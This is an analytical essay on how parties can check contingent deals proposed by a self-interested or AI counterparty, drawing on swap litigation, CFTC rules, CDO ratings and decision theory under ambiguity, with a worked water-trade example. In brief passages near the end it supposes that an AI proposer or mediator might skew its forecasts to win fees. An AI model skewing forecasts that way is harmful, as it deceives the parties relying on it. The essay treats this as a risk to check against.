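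The bank answered that it had immediately passed its side of the bet to other market participants, so it no longer had a stake in how the spread moved. The court replied that this was because the bank had already made its money. It had advised the company to take on a risk with a market value of −€80,000 and had then sold the other side of that risk at a profit. The company could not see this from the terms, since normally only the bank could do the calculation.

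The court also held that a customer buying such a complex product must know essentially as much about its risk as the bank does. The bank should have made clear that the loss could be real and ruinous, and that its own exposure was capped while the customer's was not. The damages were not reduced because the customer's managing director had failed to understand the swap, since a customer may normally rely on its adviser.

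Later rulings narrowed and clarified the duty. Noerr, a law firm that represented a bank in a related case, summarises one of them in *German Federal Court of Justice passes further judgement on swap transactions* (2015). In January 2015, the court held that an adviser must disclose the starting value only if it is also a party to the swap. It added that this value is the bank's gross margin, which the customer has to make up before the swap becomes profitable, and not a prediction that the customer will lose. In April, it applied the duty to simple swaps as well, but exempted those that hedge a matching loan.

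Although the court was right that the −€80,000 was not a forecast, the company could have learned something about the forecast from it. The swap would earn the company about €230,000 if the spread stayed where it was, yet its market value was negative. Traders must therefore have thought a fall in the spread quite likely, or have demanded a high price for bearing the risk of one. Either should have made the company doubt a sales pitch based on a widening spread. To notice this, the company needed to know both the market value and what the swap would pay if the spread did not change.

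### Italian towns and probabilistic scenarios

Italian courts asked sellers for more than a starting value. In 2003 and 2004, the town of Cattolica signed three swaps with Banca Nazionale del Lavoro. The bank paid the town €315,000 upfront under one swap and €655,000 under another. Such a payment works much like a loan, because the town may have to repay it through worse terms over the life of the swap.

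An appeal court in Bologna declared the contracts void, partly because none of them stated its mark-to-market value at signing. The court accepted that a swap is a gamble, but thought a rational gamble must be measurable. In May 2020, the joint chambers of Italy's highest civil court, the Corte di Cassazione (2020), rejected the bank's appeal. They held that a local authority could sign such a swap only if it could measure precisely what it was agreeing to. To do that, it needed to know the method for calculating the mark-to-market value, any hidden costs, and "probabilistic scenarios". In 2013, the Italian parliament had already passed a law stopping local authorities from signing most new derivatives.

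The phrase "probabilistic scenarios" seems to require banks to state the chance and cost of each outcome, which the Ille Papier staff left out. But a bank that must supply probabilities may supply ones that help it sell. Law firms report that the court took a narrower view in two 2026 orders, numbers 2262 and 2358, treating the scenarios as historical data rather than predictions and requiring less information for a simple hedge than for a speculative swap. Firms that write such summaries often act for one side in these disputes, so their summaries are weaker evidence than the orders themselves.

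A customer can check historical data against public records, but the data can still mislead, because somebody has to choose which history to show, and the right choice depends on the terms of the contract. Jansen mentions that the ten-year rate had fallen below the two-year rate only four times since 1967. That might have reassured Ille Papier, but the swap lost money long before the spread reached zero. The useful history would have been how often the spread had fallen below 0.70 and stayed there.

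The German court left the swap in place and made the bank pay damages for bad advice, while the Italian courts treated the missing information as a reason to void the contract. Voiding the contract is simpler for customers, who don't have to prove that they would have refused the deal if the bank had told them. But it also lets them wait and challenge the swap only if they lose money.

### The American disclosures and their removal

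Congress reformed the US swap market after the 2008 financial crisis, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates most American swaps, wrote the detailed rules. The CFTC's *Business Conduct Standards for Swap Dealers and Major Swap Participants With Counterparties* (2012) introduced two disclosures that customers could have used to check a dealer's valuation.

One was the *pre-trade mid-market mark*, which is the swap's market value before the dealer adds anything for profit, hedging or other costs. A customer could compare it with the offered price to see the dealer's markup. The other was a scenario analysis, which the dealer had to provide if the customer asked. The customer could help design it, and it had to include severe scenarios in which the customer lost a significant amount. The dealer also had to disclose the main assumptions behind the analysis, but not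 the confidential details of its model.

The CFTC (2025) abolished both disclosures in a final rule published on 30 December 2025 and effective 29 January 2026. It concluded that the mark gave customers no useful information and could delay trades, and that scenario analysis had proved of little use and depended on complex, subjective judgments about possible futures. It also noted that the Dodd-Frank Act, the law behind the 2012 rules, had not required either disclosure, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission doesn't require them for the swaps it regulates.

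The CFTC received four comment letters, compared with more than 120 submissions before the 2012 rules, and all four broadly supported the proposal. Only one letter discussed the mark and the scenario analysis. In it, two financial trade associations, ISDA and SIFMA, argued that the mark was premised on an imbalance of information that doesn't exist in practice. The absence of objections is weak evidence that customers didn't benefit. Dealers saved money on every swap, so they had a reason to write, whereas a town that signs one swap in ten years is unlikely to follow CFTC rulemaking.

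In February 2024, CFTC staff waived the mark requirement for some heavily traded products. *Objection of Commissioner Christy Goldsmith Romero to No-Action Letter* (2024) argued that the waiver shifted the burden of discovering a dealer's incentives back to the customer, and that the staff had relied on large banks' claims without doing their own analysis.

She also described a case suggesting that the mark was not useless. Cargill, a commodities company that deals in swaps, gave hundreds of customers marks that included only 10% of its markup on the first day and added the rest gradually over the next sixty days. A customer looking at the mark before signing could therefore miss up to 90% of the markup. According to the CFTC's 2017 order, Cargill did this because it feared that showing the full markup would reduce its earnings. It evidently expected some customers to read the figure and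 act on it. Cargill paid a $10 million penalty, one of twelve settlements over the mark totaling $117 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Eliminates PTMMM Disclosure Requirements for Swap Entities* (2025).

The settlements also show that a customer who used the mark to check the dealer's price was still relying on the dealer, who calculated it. The check worked only as long as a regulator was willing to audit the marks and fine dealers who got them wrong.

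The evidence on scenario analysis is harder to interpret, because everyone agrees that customers almost never asked for one, but the reason is unclear. In its estimate of the paperwork involved, the CFTC suggests that many customers may not have found the analysis useful, or that dealers may have been unwilling to do business with a customer who insisted on it, because it was expensive to prepare. Customers' lack of interest would be a good reason to abolish the requirement, but dealers' unwillingness would not. The CFTC doesn't say in the rule which explanation matters more.

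Dealers must still disclose a swap's material risks and their own conflicts of interest before the customer signs, except for certain swaps that the parties trade on exchanges or intend to clear through a central clearing house. For some swaps, dealers must also provide a daily valuation after signing, which no longer has to be a mid-market value. This valuation can help the customer decide when to exit the swap, but it comes too late to inform the decision to sign.

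### Independent representatives for public bodies

Another American rule is meant to ensure that the customer has its own expert, rather than more information from the seller. Before signing a swap with what the CFTC calls a special entity, a dealer must have a reasonable basis to believe that the customer has a qualified independent representative. Special entities include federal agencies, states, cities, other local public bodies, pension plans and endowments.

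The representative must know enough to evaluate the swap and its risks, act in the customer's best interests, and assess whether the price is fair and the swap appropriate. The representative must also be independent of the dealer. For example, the representative cannot have worked for the dealer, or been recommended by it, in the past year. The second condition matters because a dealer that suggests its own checker has a lot of influence over the result.

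Congress had good reason to worry about such customers. The Consumer Federation of America, in a comment on the 2012 rules that Goldsmith Romero cites, described how J.P. Morgan charged Jefferson County, Alabama, a $647 million termination fee after the county could not make a swap payment. The county laid off workers and raised its sewer charges.

The December 2025 rule kept this requirement but exempted swaps that the parties intend to clear immediately through a clearing house, if the swaps trade on a recognized platform or the dealer doesn't know who the customer is. The CFTC reasoned that these products are standardized and that customers can get information about them elsewhere. The requirement still covers custom swaps, which are harder to value.

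Dealers can usually satisfy the rule by relying on the customer's written statements that it has a suitable representative. Standard industry documents, which more than 32,000 entities have signed, already contain these statements. The rule therefore makes it likely that the customer has an independent expert, but doesn't guarantee that the expert has produced a separate forecast. It also applies only to certain customers. If Ille Papier had been an American company buying its swap in 2015, the dealer would have had to give it the mark and offer it a scenario analysis, but not check that it had an adviser.

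### Structured credit: safe on average, dangerous in a crisis

A similar problem arose on a much larger scale before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks bought mortgages and other debts, pooled them into *collateralized debt obligations* (CDOs), and sold claims on each pool in layers called *tranches*. The senior tranche is paid first, so it loses money only if a large part of the pool defaults. The banks paid rating agencies to assess the CDOs, and many investors relied on the ratings because they couldn't do their own valuations.

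In "Economic Catastrophe Bonds" (2009), Joshua Coval, Jakub Jurek and Erik Stafford examined how ratings based on the chance of default leave out the economic conditions in which a bond defaults. Suppose two bonds each have a 1% chance of default. One may fail at any time because of bad luck at a single company, while the other fails only in a severe recession. Both get the same rating, but the second should be cheaper because it fails just when the investor's other assets are losing value and money is hardest to replace.

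Senior tranches resemble the second bond, because so many debts fail together only in a widespread crisis. Coval, Jurek and Stafford compared them with stock market options with similar payoffs, and concluded that tranche investors were getting far too little compensation. Pierre Collin-Dufresne, Robert Goldstein and Fan Yang disputed this in 2012, finding with a different model that the pre-crisis prices of tranches and options were consistent with each other. They disagree about whether investors paid too much, but neither side disputes that two investments with the same chance of loss can differ greatly in when the loss comes.

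The district in the water deal faces the same problem. It would lose $16 million in a severe drought, when its farmers already have less water and income, so the average payoff makes the deal look better than it is even if the forecast is right.

Pooling created a second problem, because a senior tranche's risk depends on how likely the bonds are to default together. Suppose two bonds each have a 10% chance of default, and the tranche loses money only if both default. That happens 1% of the time if the defaults are independent, 2.8% if they have a correlation of 0.2 (a mild tendency to default together), and 10% if the bonds always default together. The 10% estimate for each bond is correct in all three cases, so an investor who carefully checked every bond would not find an error in the assumed correlation. A proposer can make the same mistake with a contract that pays out only when several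 things go wrong at once.

The rating agencies had models for rating CDOs, but they didn't always follow them. In "Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?" (2012), John Griffin and Dragon Tang examined 916 CDOs and compared how much of each pool a leading agency's main model would have rated AAA, the safest grade, with how much the agency actually rated AAA. The agency often gave the AAA rating to more of the pool than its model would have.

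The agency made the largest adjustments where its model had allowed the smallest AAA share, and the CDOs with larger adjustments later suffered worse downgrades. An adjustment may be justified when an analyst has information that the model leaves out, but if that were the explanation here, the adjusted CDOs should have done about as well as the others. An investor who had inspected the model and found it sound would have missed the problem, because the agency made the adjustments after running the model.

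### When a buyer cannot find the trick

In all these cases, a buyer with enough skill and the right documents could have found the problem. Sanjeev Arora, Boaz Barak, Markus Brunnermeier and Rong Ge asked whether a seller could build a bad derivative that buyers had no practical way to detect. Their paper, "Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products", first appeared in 2009.

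In their model, a bank owns many groups of loans and knows that some of the groups are bad. It builds many derivatives, each based on a different mix of groups. Buyers can see which groups each derivative contains, but not which groups are bad. If the bank mixes the groups at random, the bad ones are spread thinly and each derivative is reasonably safe. A dishonest bank can instead pack the bad groups into a few derivatives, making those much more likely to fail, while still making the whole collection look random.

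A buyer with unlimited computing power would catch the trick, because the few bad derivatives share more loan groups with one another than chance would explain. But if a bank sells 1,000 derivatives and 10 are bad, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ possible sets of 10 to examine. Computer scientists call this search the *planted dense subgraph* problem, and nobody knows a method that solves hard versions of it in a reasonable time. A real buyer can therefore only lower its price for every derivative, including the good ones.

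The result assumes that no fast method exists for solving the problem. Most experts consider this plausible, but nobody has proved it. The assumption is stronger than the conjecture that P is not equal to NP, because it requires the problem to be hard in typical cases, not just the worst ones. The result also concerns what happens as the number of derivatives grows, so it cannot guarantee that a fast computer would fail on any particular collection.

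A more practical objection is that buyers can change the rules instead of searching for the trick. David Zuckerman showed in "Pseudorandom Financial Derivatives" (2011) that if sellers must combine the loans according to certain fixed patterns, it hardly matters where they put the bad ones. Buyers then only need to check that the seller followed the pattern, which is easy. Inspecting the loans directly would also reveal the bad ones without a search.

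Hidden patterns of this kind probably contributed little to the crisis. Griffin and Tang's findings suggest that sellers didn't need them, since investors were accepting ratings that the agency's own model didn't support. The result remains useful as a warning that even with full disclosure of the contracts, a buyer may be unable to tell an honest seller from a dishonest one.

### How far the comparison with AI extends

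The Ille Papier swap is closest to a deal proposed by the other party's AI agent, because in both cases whoever recommends the terms also gains from them. A neutral AI mediator is more like an adviser that isn't a party to the swap. Under the German ruling of January 2015, such an adviser has no duty to disclose the swap's starting value. A developer that earns a fee for every signed agreement would still have a reason to skew the mediator's forecast, but a rule modelled on the German one would not cover the mediator.

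The German remedy also assumes that the seller has a second valuation to disclose. Deutsche Bank's staff told the customer something about the spread that differed from what the bank's pricing model implied, and the court could compare the two. Some AI proposers will have something similar, such as the scores they used to choose among possible deals. A language model that writes a proposal directly may have no separate calculation to compare with its stated forecast.

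Many AI-proposed deals would also lack the advantage of market prices. Traders buy and sell interest-rate contracts every day, so the bank could use current prices in its model. Few comparable prices exist for the risk of a drought in one river basin or a late delivery by a supplier. A district could still ask the mediator for a valuation, but it would rest on the mediator's own assumptions rather than those of people who had staked money on them.

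But calculating payoffs has become much easier. In 2005, working through the Ille Papier formula took skills that the company probably didn't have, whereas today an ordinary AI assistant could produce the table above in seconds. This removes only part of the proposer's advantage, because the table doesn't show how likely each payoff is. The proposer can also use cheap computing to write more complicated terms, even for small deals that no bank would have bothered to customize.

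Cheap computing weakens one argument for dropping the scenario analysis. American dealers may have turned away customers who asked for one because it was costly to prepare. An AI proposer could attach a payoff table to every contingent deal at almost no cost, so the party would not have to risk losing the deal by asking for it.

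## Checks that need few or no probabilities

Some checks on a deal need only its payoff table and no probabilities. It makes sense to start with these, because a proposer cannot distort them by skewing probabilities. Other checks need one probability, a range, or a complete forecast as a starting point. Most of the theory behind them comes from economics and control engineering. It applies no matter who supplied the forecast, so it carries over to AI proposers without much change.

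In the water deal, the city pays a fee of $2 million every year. Taking this fee out of the net payoffs shows what the mediator thinks the transferred water is worth to each side, in millions of dollars.

| State | Worth to the farms | Worth to the city | Joint surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year (no transfer) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate drought | 6 | 8 | +2 |
| Severe drought | 18 | 26 | +8 |

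### Dominance

If a party's net payoff is at least zero in every state and above zero in one of them, it can accept the deal without any forecast. Decision theorists call this *dominance*. Theories that differ in how they handle unknown probabilities tend to include this principle. In *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* (2023), Hansen and Sargent compare several such theories and list the principle as an axiom called monotonicity, which says that if one option is at least as good as another in every state, a person should like it at least as much.

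The deal fails for the district, which loses $4 million in a moderate drought and $16 million in a severe one. It also fails for the city, which pays $2 million in normal years and gets nothing. A fixed yearly fee makes this unavoidable, because no water moves in a normal year and one side can gain only at the other's expense.

Different terms could pass. Suppose the city paid nothing in normal years, $7 million for water in a moderate drought and $22 million in a severe one. Each side's net payoffs would then be $0, $1 million and $4 million. The joint surplus would be the same as before, and no forecast of droughts could make the deal bad for either side. So a district that distrusts the mediator's probabilities can ask for terms that don't depend on them. But the city would lose its insurance and owe $22 million in a year when it is already short of water, and the district would lose a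 steady income. Both might reasonably prefer the fixed fee, but they would then be relying on a forecast.

A dominance check can miss losses within a state, because each payoff in the table is an average over everything that state covers. Suppose half of all severe droughts cost the farms $10 million and the other half cost them $26 million. The average is still $18 million, so the $22 million payment still shows a gain of $4 million, but the district would lose $4 million in the worse half. Whoever defines the states can therefore make a deal pass by defining them broadly. A deal that passes can also be a poor bargain. Payments of $6.1 million and $18.1 million would give the district a small gain in every drought and leave nearly all of the surplus with the city.

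### Joint surplus in each state

Adding the two sides' net payoffs in each state shows whether the deal creates anything to share. The fee cancels out because one side pays what the other receives. The water deal passes because the sum is positive in both kinds of drought.

If the joint surplus were zero in every state, the two expected payoffs would add up to zero under any single forecast. For parties that care only about average payoffs, any apparent gain to both would then come entirely from their different forecasts, as in Ana and Ben's bet on the rain. The payoffs from ordinary insurance also add up to zero or less in money, but insurance can still help both sides if one of them can bear the risk more easily. So when the joint surplus is zero in every state, the district still has to find out whether one side is paying the other to carry a risk or the two are betting.

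The same sums can also reveal a hidden bet inside a deal that does create value. If both sides use the same forecast, their expected gains add up to a weighted average of the joint surpluses in the possible outcomes, so the total cannot exceed the largest of those surpluses. If their estimates add up to more, they must be using different forecasts. Jessie Jumpshot and the Sharks together expected to gain $5.9 million from a deal whose joint surplus was $0.9 million whether or not the team won the title.

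The check is more precise with some probabilities. Suppose the mediator tells the district that the chance of a severe drought is 5% and tells the city that it is 10%, with the extra five points taken from normal years. The district then expects to gain $0.5 million and the city $1.4 million, for a total of $1.9 million. But the expected joint surplus is only $0.6 million on the district's forecast and $1.0 million on the city's. At least $0.9 million of the apparent gain therefore comes from the mediator giving them different forecasts.

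This check needs the other party's payoffs, which are often private. If a city reveals how badly it needs water in a drought, the district may raise its price. A trusted mediator could collect both sets of figures and publish only the sums, but with two parties, the district could subtract its own payoffs to get the city's. The mediator could instead announce only whether the joint surplus is positive in each state. That reveals less, but the district would have to trust the mediator's arithmetic and the city's honesty.

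A positive joint surplus also doesn't show how the two sides share it, as the district's losses in droughts make clear.

### Break-even probabilities

The *break-even probability* of a state is the probability at which a party's expected net payoff is zero. To calculate it, the district needs its own payoffs and some assumption about the remaining states, but not the mediator's estimate for that state.

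Let m be the probability of a moderate drought and s the probability of a severe one. The district receives $2 million every year and gives up water worth 6 in a moderate drought and 18 in a severe one, so its expected net payoff is 2 − 6m − 18s. The city's is 8m + 26s − 2. If m is 10%, then

district: 2 − 0.6 − 18s > 0, so s < 1.4 / 18, or about 7.8%

city: 0.8 + 26s − 2 > 0, so s > 1.2 / 26, or about 4.6%.

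The district now has to judge only whether severe droughts come more or less often than about once in 13 years, which is easier than estimating how likely one is. An official who recalls three severe droughts in the past 25 years has good reason to stop and investigate, even though three are far too few for a precise estimate.

Both sides gain only if severe droughts happen between about once every 13 years and once every 22 years. The next table shows how this range changes with the chance of a moderate drought.

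| Moderate drought | City gains if severe drought is above | District gains if severe drought is below |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2% | 9.4% |
| 10% | 4.6% | 7.8% |
| 15% | 3.1% | 6.1% |
| 20% | 1.5% | 4.4% |

The window stays about three percentage points wide, but its position shifts a lot with the frequency of moderate droughts. A 7% chance of severe drought suits both sides if moderate droughts come in 10% of years, but the district loses money if they come in 15%. Few people know the odds of rare droughts that precisely. A fixed fee therefore makes the water trade partly a bet on the weather, though neither side wants to bet.

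The district can learn little from the city's willingness to sign. If the city has its own forecast and cares only about averages, its signature suggests that it puts the probability of severe drought above 4.6%, the lower end of the window. That should not reassure the district, whose danger is a probability above the upper end. If the city relied on the mediator's 5%, its signature adds no information.

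Both limits assume that a dollar lost in a terrible year counts the same as any other dollar. Suppose the district would find losing $16 million at once as bad as losing $24 million in small amounts over many years. Replacing −16 with −24 lowers its break-even probability from 7.8% to 5.4%, just above the mediator's forecast.

### Sets of forecasts

A party that cannot settle on one forecast may still be able to give a range. Suppose the district, after talking to a hydrologist, thinks the chance of a severe drought is between 3% and 8% and the chance of a moderate one is between 8% and 15%. Its *forecast set* contains every combination of probabilities within those limits.

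Finding the worst and best cases in the set is a *linear programme*, which means making a weighted sum as small or as large as possible within limits that are also weighted sums. For its worst case, the district looks for the probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ that minimize

2p₁ − 4p₂ − 16p₃

where the three add up to 1, p₂ lies between 0.08 and 0.15, and p₃ lies between 0.03 and 0.08. The extremes of a linear programme always occur at corners of the permitted region. This one has four, so the district can check them by hand.

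| Moderate drought | Severe drought | District | City |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 3% | +0.98 | −0.58 |
| 15% | 3% | +0.56 | −0.02 |
| 8% | 8% | +0.08 | +0.72 |
| 15% | 8% | −0.34 | +1.28 |

The district's expected net payoff runs from −$0.34 million to +$0.98 million a year. With more states or more complicated limits, an ordinary spreadsheet can do the search. The search can also use partial knowledge that falls short of a forecast. If old records convinced the district that droughts of both kinds together come in at most 17% of years, it could add the condition p₂ + p₃ ≤ 0.17. The worst case would then be drought probabilities of 9% and 8%, with an expected net payoff of +$0.02 million a year.

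#### Rules for deciding

Economists have proposed several rules for choosing between options using a set of forecasts. The best known is the *maxmin* rule, which values each option at its lowest expected payoff under any forecast in the set and picks the option with the highest value. Gilboa and Schmeidler, in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989), showed which principles lead to this rule.

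Part of their motivation was a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones, and another holds 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Many people would rather bet on the first urn, whichever colour wins. No single probability can explain this, because these people would have to think that red and black are both less than 50% likely in the second urn. A person who has a range of probabilities and judges each bet by its worst case would choose this way.

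Standard theory requires that a preference between two options hold when each is mixed with the same third option. Gilboa and Schmeidler kept this requirement only for cases where the third option has the same prospects in every state. They added that someone who is indifferent between two options should like a mixture of them at least as much as either one, because a mixture can work as a hedge. A contract that pays $10 if it rains and another that pays $10 if it stays dry are both uncertain, but half of each pays $5 for sure. Anyone who accepts these principles and some more routine ones behaves as if applying the maxmin rule to some set of forecasts. The theorem doesn't identify which forecasts should be in the set, which is the hard part for a party checking a proposal.

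In *Knightian decision theory. Part I* (2002, first circulated in 1986), Bewley proposed a rule under which a person leaves the status quo only for an option that has a higher expected value under every forecast in the set. He called this preference for the status quo *inertia* and argued that it is consistent with rationality but not required by it.

Bewley was partly trying to explain why people who often disagree rarely bet. In the standard theory, if two people with the same goals and information would choose differently, they must hold different probabilities, so they should be willing to bet with each other. Under Bewley's rule, they bet on an event only if the lowest probability one of them considers reasonable is higher than the highest the other considers reasonable. The mediator gave Ana and Ben figures of 60% and 40%, but they have no idea how far to trust either one, so they would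 probably not bet.

*Objective and Subjective Rationality* applies both rules to one set of forecasts. It treats an option as objectively rational if it is at least as good as the alternatives under every forecast, and uses the maxmin rule for choices that this test leaves open. With the district's set of forecasts, the water deal fails both rules, assuming that droughts are bad for the farms with or without the deal.

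If the city uses the same set, the two rules lead it to different decisions. Without the deal, water shortages cost the city $8 million in a moderate drought and $26 million in a severe one, which averages $3.28 million a year under the most pessimistic forecast in the set. With the deal, it pays $2 million a year whatever happens. Under the maxmin rule, the city compares $3.28 million with $2 million and accepts. But if droughts are as rare as the set allows, shortages would cost only $1.42 million a year, less than the fee, so under Bewley's rule the city rejects the deal. A city following the maxmin rule acts as if it believed the most pessimistic forecast. Bewley similarly complained that people who follow the maxmin rule may behave much like people with a single forecast.

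#### The cost of caution

One objection to such rules is that they rule out good deals. The district would gain at three of the four corners, and by $0.32 million a year at the midpoint of its ranges. The forecasts under which it loses cover only about 15% of the area of the set. A party can also make nearly any deal fail by widening its ranges, and a nervous official who won't be blamed for a missed opportunity has an incentive to do so. Bewley considered the reluctance realistic because an investor who finds an opportunity hard to evaluate will probably pass it up.

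In this case, neither side would sign under Bewley's rule, even though the expected joint surplus is between $0.40 million and $0.94 million a year across the set. Changing the fee cannot fix this, because the district would need at least $2.34 million a year to gain under every forecast and the city could pay at most $1.42 million. The payments of $7 million and $22 million on delivery would satisfy both sides under every forecast. A failed check is therefore a better reason to renegotiate the terms than to walk away.

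If the terms cannot change, the rule should depend on how much the party can afford to lose. A large city that makes hundreds of small contracts a year can use the middle of its range and let the errors average out. A district that could go bankrupt in one bad year has more reason to look at the worst corner. The −$0.34 million there is an average, so the district could lose more than that.

### The nearest forecast that reverses the verdict

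A forecast set might include a severe drought probability of 8% but exclude 8.1%, though nobody could justify that exact cutoff. Another approach is to start from one forecast and find the smallest change to it that would make the deal no longer worthwhile. That change is the *robustness margin*.

To define "smallest", we need a distance between forecasts. A common choice is *relative entropy*. If p is the original forecast and q is the alternative, it is

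D = q₁ ln(q₁/p₁) + q₂ ln(q₂/p₂) + q₃ ln(q₃/p₃),

measured in units called nats. It is zero when the two forecasts are the same and grows as they move apart. The district wants the q with the smallest D for which its expected net payoff is zero. Calculus gives the form of the answer:

q = p × exp(−θ × payoff), rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1.

When θ is zero, the probabilities match the original forecast. As θ rises, gains become less likely and losses more likely, with larger increases for larger losses. The district raises θ until its expected net payoff reaches zero, at about θ = 0.0242.

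| State | Payoff | Mediator's forecast | Multiplied by | Nearest reversing forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal year | +2 | 85% | 0.95 | 81.5% |
| Moderate drought | −4 | 10% | 1.10 | 11.1% |
| Severe drought | −16 | 5% | 1.47 | 7.4% |

The expected payoff is now 1.63 − 0.44 − 1.19 = 0, and the distance between the two forecasts is about 0.006 nats. That is slightly less than the distance between a fair coin and one that lands heads 56% of the time, and it would take centuries of annual records to tell the forecasts apart with confidence. The probability of severe drought needs to reach only 7.4%, instead of the 7.8% found earlier, because moderate drought has become more likely too. A party that tests one probability at a time will overestimate how wrong the forecast can be before the expected payoff falls to zero.

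The same calculation for the city gives 85.5%, 9.8% and 4.7%, at a distance of about 0.00014 nats. By this measure the city's verdict is more than forty times as fragile, which was hard to see from the original table of expected payoffs.

Hansen and Sargent use the same exponential reweighting, which they brought into economics from *robust control*, a branch of engineering that designs controllers to keep working when the model of the machine is somewhat wrong. Their decision maker has one model and fears that it is wrong in ways nobody can specify. For each option, an imaginary opponent picks the alternative model that does the most damage after subtracting a penalty proportional to its distance from the original. The resulting worst case shifts probability towards bad outcomes, and more strongly the worse they are. Hansen and Sargent repeat a description of this as a statistical version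 of Murphy's law.

In that approach, the decision maker first decides how much error to guard against and then looks for a good option. The robustness margin starts from the option instead and is the amount of error at which that option stops being good. The two are closely connected. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2006) relates limits on relative entropy to Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule. If the district's forecast set contained every forecast within some distance of the mediator's, the district would gain in the worst case as long as that distance was less than 0.006 nats.

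The choice of distance is somewhat arbitrary, and Hansen and Sargent list several others. It makes little difference here, since a quadratic measure gives 81.4%, 11.3% and 7.4%. A more serious limitation is that the margin does not depend on the size of the stakes. If every payoff in the water deal were a thousand times larger, the nearest reversing forecast would be the same, though the district would have far more reason to worry about it.

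### Info-gap theory and its critics

Yakov Ben-Haim developed *info-gap theory* for cases in which nobody can say how wrong an estimate might be. In *Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (2012), he contrasts it with planning for the worst case, which is useful when a party can describe that case sensibly. If the party can't, because the process is changing or poorly understood, it may end up guarding against everything the laws of physics allow. Ben-Haim proposes asking instead how wrong the model can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable.

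The district can work out how wrong the mediator's drought probabilities would have to be for it to lose money, without using entropy or logarithms. Suppose both probabilities are off by the same percentage. At the mediator's figures, the district expects to give up water worth 0.10 × 6 + 0.05 × 18 = $1.5 million a year for a $2 million fee. The droughts could therefore be up to a third more likely, at 13.3% and 6.7%, before the district lost money. The city expects to receive water worth $2.1 million for the same fee, so it would lose money if the droughts were more than about 5% less likely.

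The margin also depends on what the party needs. If the district must clear $0.2 million a year to cover its costs, the droughts can be only 20% more likely than forecast. If it insists on the full $0.5 million that the mediator promised, it has no margin. Ben-Haim therefore recommends deciding what outcome is acceptable and choosing the option that achieves it under the largest errors, instead of the option with the best predicted result. He argues that this is often, though not always, the most likely way to succeed.

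This method can cover errors in payoffs as well as probabilities. If droughts are more likely than forecast and also cost the farms more, the two errors multiply. An error of about 15% in each is enough to cancel the district's gain.

Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher, has criticized the theory since 2006. *A bird's view of info‐gap decision theory* argues that its robustness model is a simple case of the maximin model, a worst-case rule that Abraham Wald introduced in the 1940s, and is equivalent to an established measure, the radius of stability. That criticism is partly about originality. The more important criticism is that the method is local, because it starts from one estimate and measures how far a party can move from it before something goes wrong. *Debunking Info-Gap decision theory* points out that its users apply it where the estimate is poor and the range of possibilities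 is vast. A decision that tolerates small errors around a bad estimate may do badly in almost all other cases.

Ben-Haim answered that every theory of robustness has to start from the analyst's models, and that a large margin extends well beyond the neighbourhood of the estimate. He wrote that whether a margin is large enough is a matter of judgment, which critics see as the weak point. *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2013) quotes a paper by Keith Hayes and colleagues, who objected that users appeal to the plausibility of an estimate while claiming not to need the concept of plausibility. Sniedovich (2022) repeated the same objections in a review of one of Ben-Haim's later chapters.

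Sniedovich's criticism is the more pressing one for a party that got its estimate from the proposer, because a dishonest proposer can increase the margin by skewing the forecast. Suppose the mediator puts the chance of severe drought at 2% when it is really 8%, and correctly puts moderate drought at 10%. The district would then expect to give up water worth only $0.96 million a year. The margin would rise from a third to more than 100%, so the district would conclude that droughts could be twice as likely as forecast without harming it, when it would already be losing money at the true probabilities.

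The same is true of the margin in relative entropy, which also starts from the mediator's forecast. A small margin still gives the district good reason to hold back, because the deal looks fragile even on figures that may favour it. A large margin is reassuring only if the starting forecast comes from someone other than the proposer, or if the party knows how large such forecasters' errors usually are.

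### The payoffs and the list of states

All of these calculations take the list of states as given, and nearly all take the payoffs as given too. Adding the orchard trees that the district forgot is enough to overturn every result. If a severe drought kills the trees, the water is worth $30 million to the farms instead of $18 million. The payment of $22 million on delivery, which passed the dominance check, then leaves the district $8 million worse off, and the joint surplus in a severe drought turns negative. With moderate drought at 10%, the district's break-even probability for a severe one falls from 7.8% to just under 4.7%, so the range in which both sides gain almost disappears and excludes the mediator's 5%.

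A missing state, such as a second severe drought in a row, is harder to notice than a mistaken payoff. The reweighting formula multiplies each probability in the original forecast, so a state with zero probability stays at zero, however large θ becomes. Wider ranges for moderate and severe droughts don't add the missing state either. To find it, the district has to consider how its wells, farms and finances could fail, not only the three rows in the mediator's table.

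## Stress tests on scenarios the party chooses

A *stress test* calculates what a deal would pay in chosen adverse scenarios, however unlikely. The district bases these scenarios on its own worries, so the test can reveal states and losses that the mediator left out or understated.

### Testing the water deal

The district begins by listing everything its payoffs depend on, including rainfall, the level of its wells, crop prices, the health of its orchards, the cost of pumping and whether the city pays on time.

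Next, the district picks a severe value for each item and combines these values, because bad events often do more harm together than separately. *Effective Scenarios in Multistage Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2021) examines a two-stage model of a water system. When the researchers planned most cautiously, the only sequence that mattered was low supply, high demand and a broken treatment plant in both stages.

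The district then recalculates the payments from the contract itself, since the mediator's summary may leave out a clause or describe it in a way that is accurate only in ordinary years. Suppose the contract requires the district to deliver 20,000 acre-feet of water in a severe drought (an acre-foot is about 1.2 million litres). At $900 an acre-foot, that water is worth $18 million to the farms, which matches the mediator's figure. Another clause lets the district postpone a quarter of the delivery to the following year, but it can't postpone again until it has delivered the postponed water.

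The clause helps if the next year is normal, when water is worth only about $100 an acre-foot to the farms. If there is another severe drought the next year, the district must deliver 25,000 acre-feet with its wells already low. Suppose each acre-foot is then worth $1,680 to the farms. The table compares the two cases, in millions of dollars over two years, for a district that uses its right to postpone.

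| Sequence | From the mediator's summary | From the contract, with low wells |
|---|---|---|
| Severe drought, then a normal year | −14 | −10 |
| Two severe droughts | −32 | −51.5 |

In the second sequence, the district loses $11.5 million in the first year and $40 million in the next. The low wells account for $15.6 million of the $19.5 million difference from the summary, and the postponed water accounts for the other $3.9 million. The mediator missed both effects because it treated each year separately.

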